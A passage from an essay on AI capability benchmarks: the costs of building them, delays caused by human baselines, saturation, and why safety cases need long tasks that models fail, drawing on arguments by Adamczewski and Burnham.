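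Adamczewski accepts that costs will rise but expects the benefits to rise too, because knowing what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful. If every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests judging benchmark spending as a share of AI companies' revenue, and by that standard a few million dollars is small. This is a persuasive argument that the money exists, but it doesn't show that the money will reach independent evaluators. METR cites limited capacity as a reason some major models have no published horizon.

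Delay is harder to solve with money. On the podcast, the host objected that AI might master a benchmark during the six months it took to build. Adamczewski replied that builders can do much of the work in parallel with more people, and that AI speeds up the rest. This helps less with human baselines, because even if a builder hires ten people at once, each still needs five weeks to finish a 200-hour task at 40 hours a week. The best AI horizon would grow by about a quarter in that time.

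Burnham also points out that sudden jumps in ability have saturated many benchmarks before, once around GPT-4 and again when reasoning models arrived, and that people devised harder ones each time. He thinks even a benchmark that is saturated on the day of release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result, as MirrorCode's early tasks did.

That reply works for anyone who wants to know what AI can do. The pessimists' post is about upper bounds, or evidence of what AI can't yet do. A saturated benchmark is little help with these, because a model that passes every available task may be just above their level or far beyond it. If a company's safety case rests on a model being unable to do a month of engineering alone, the company needs month-long tasks that the model has had a fair chance at and failed.
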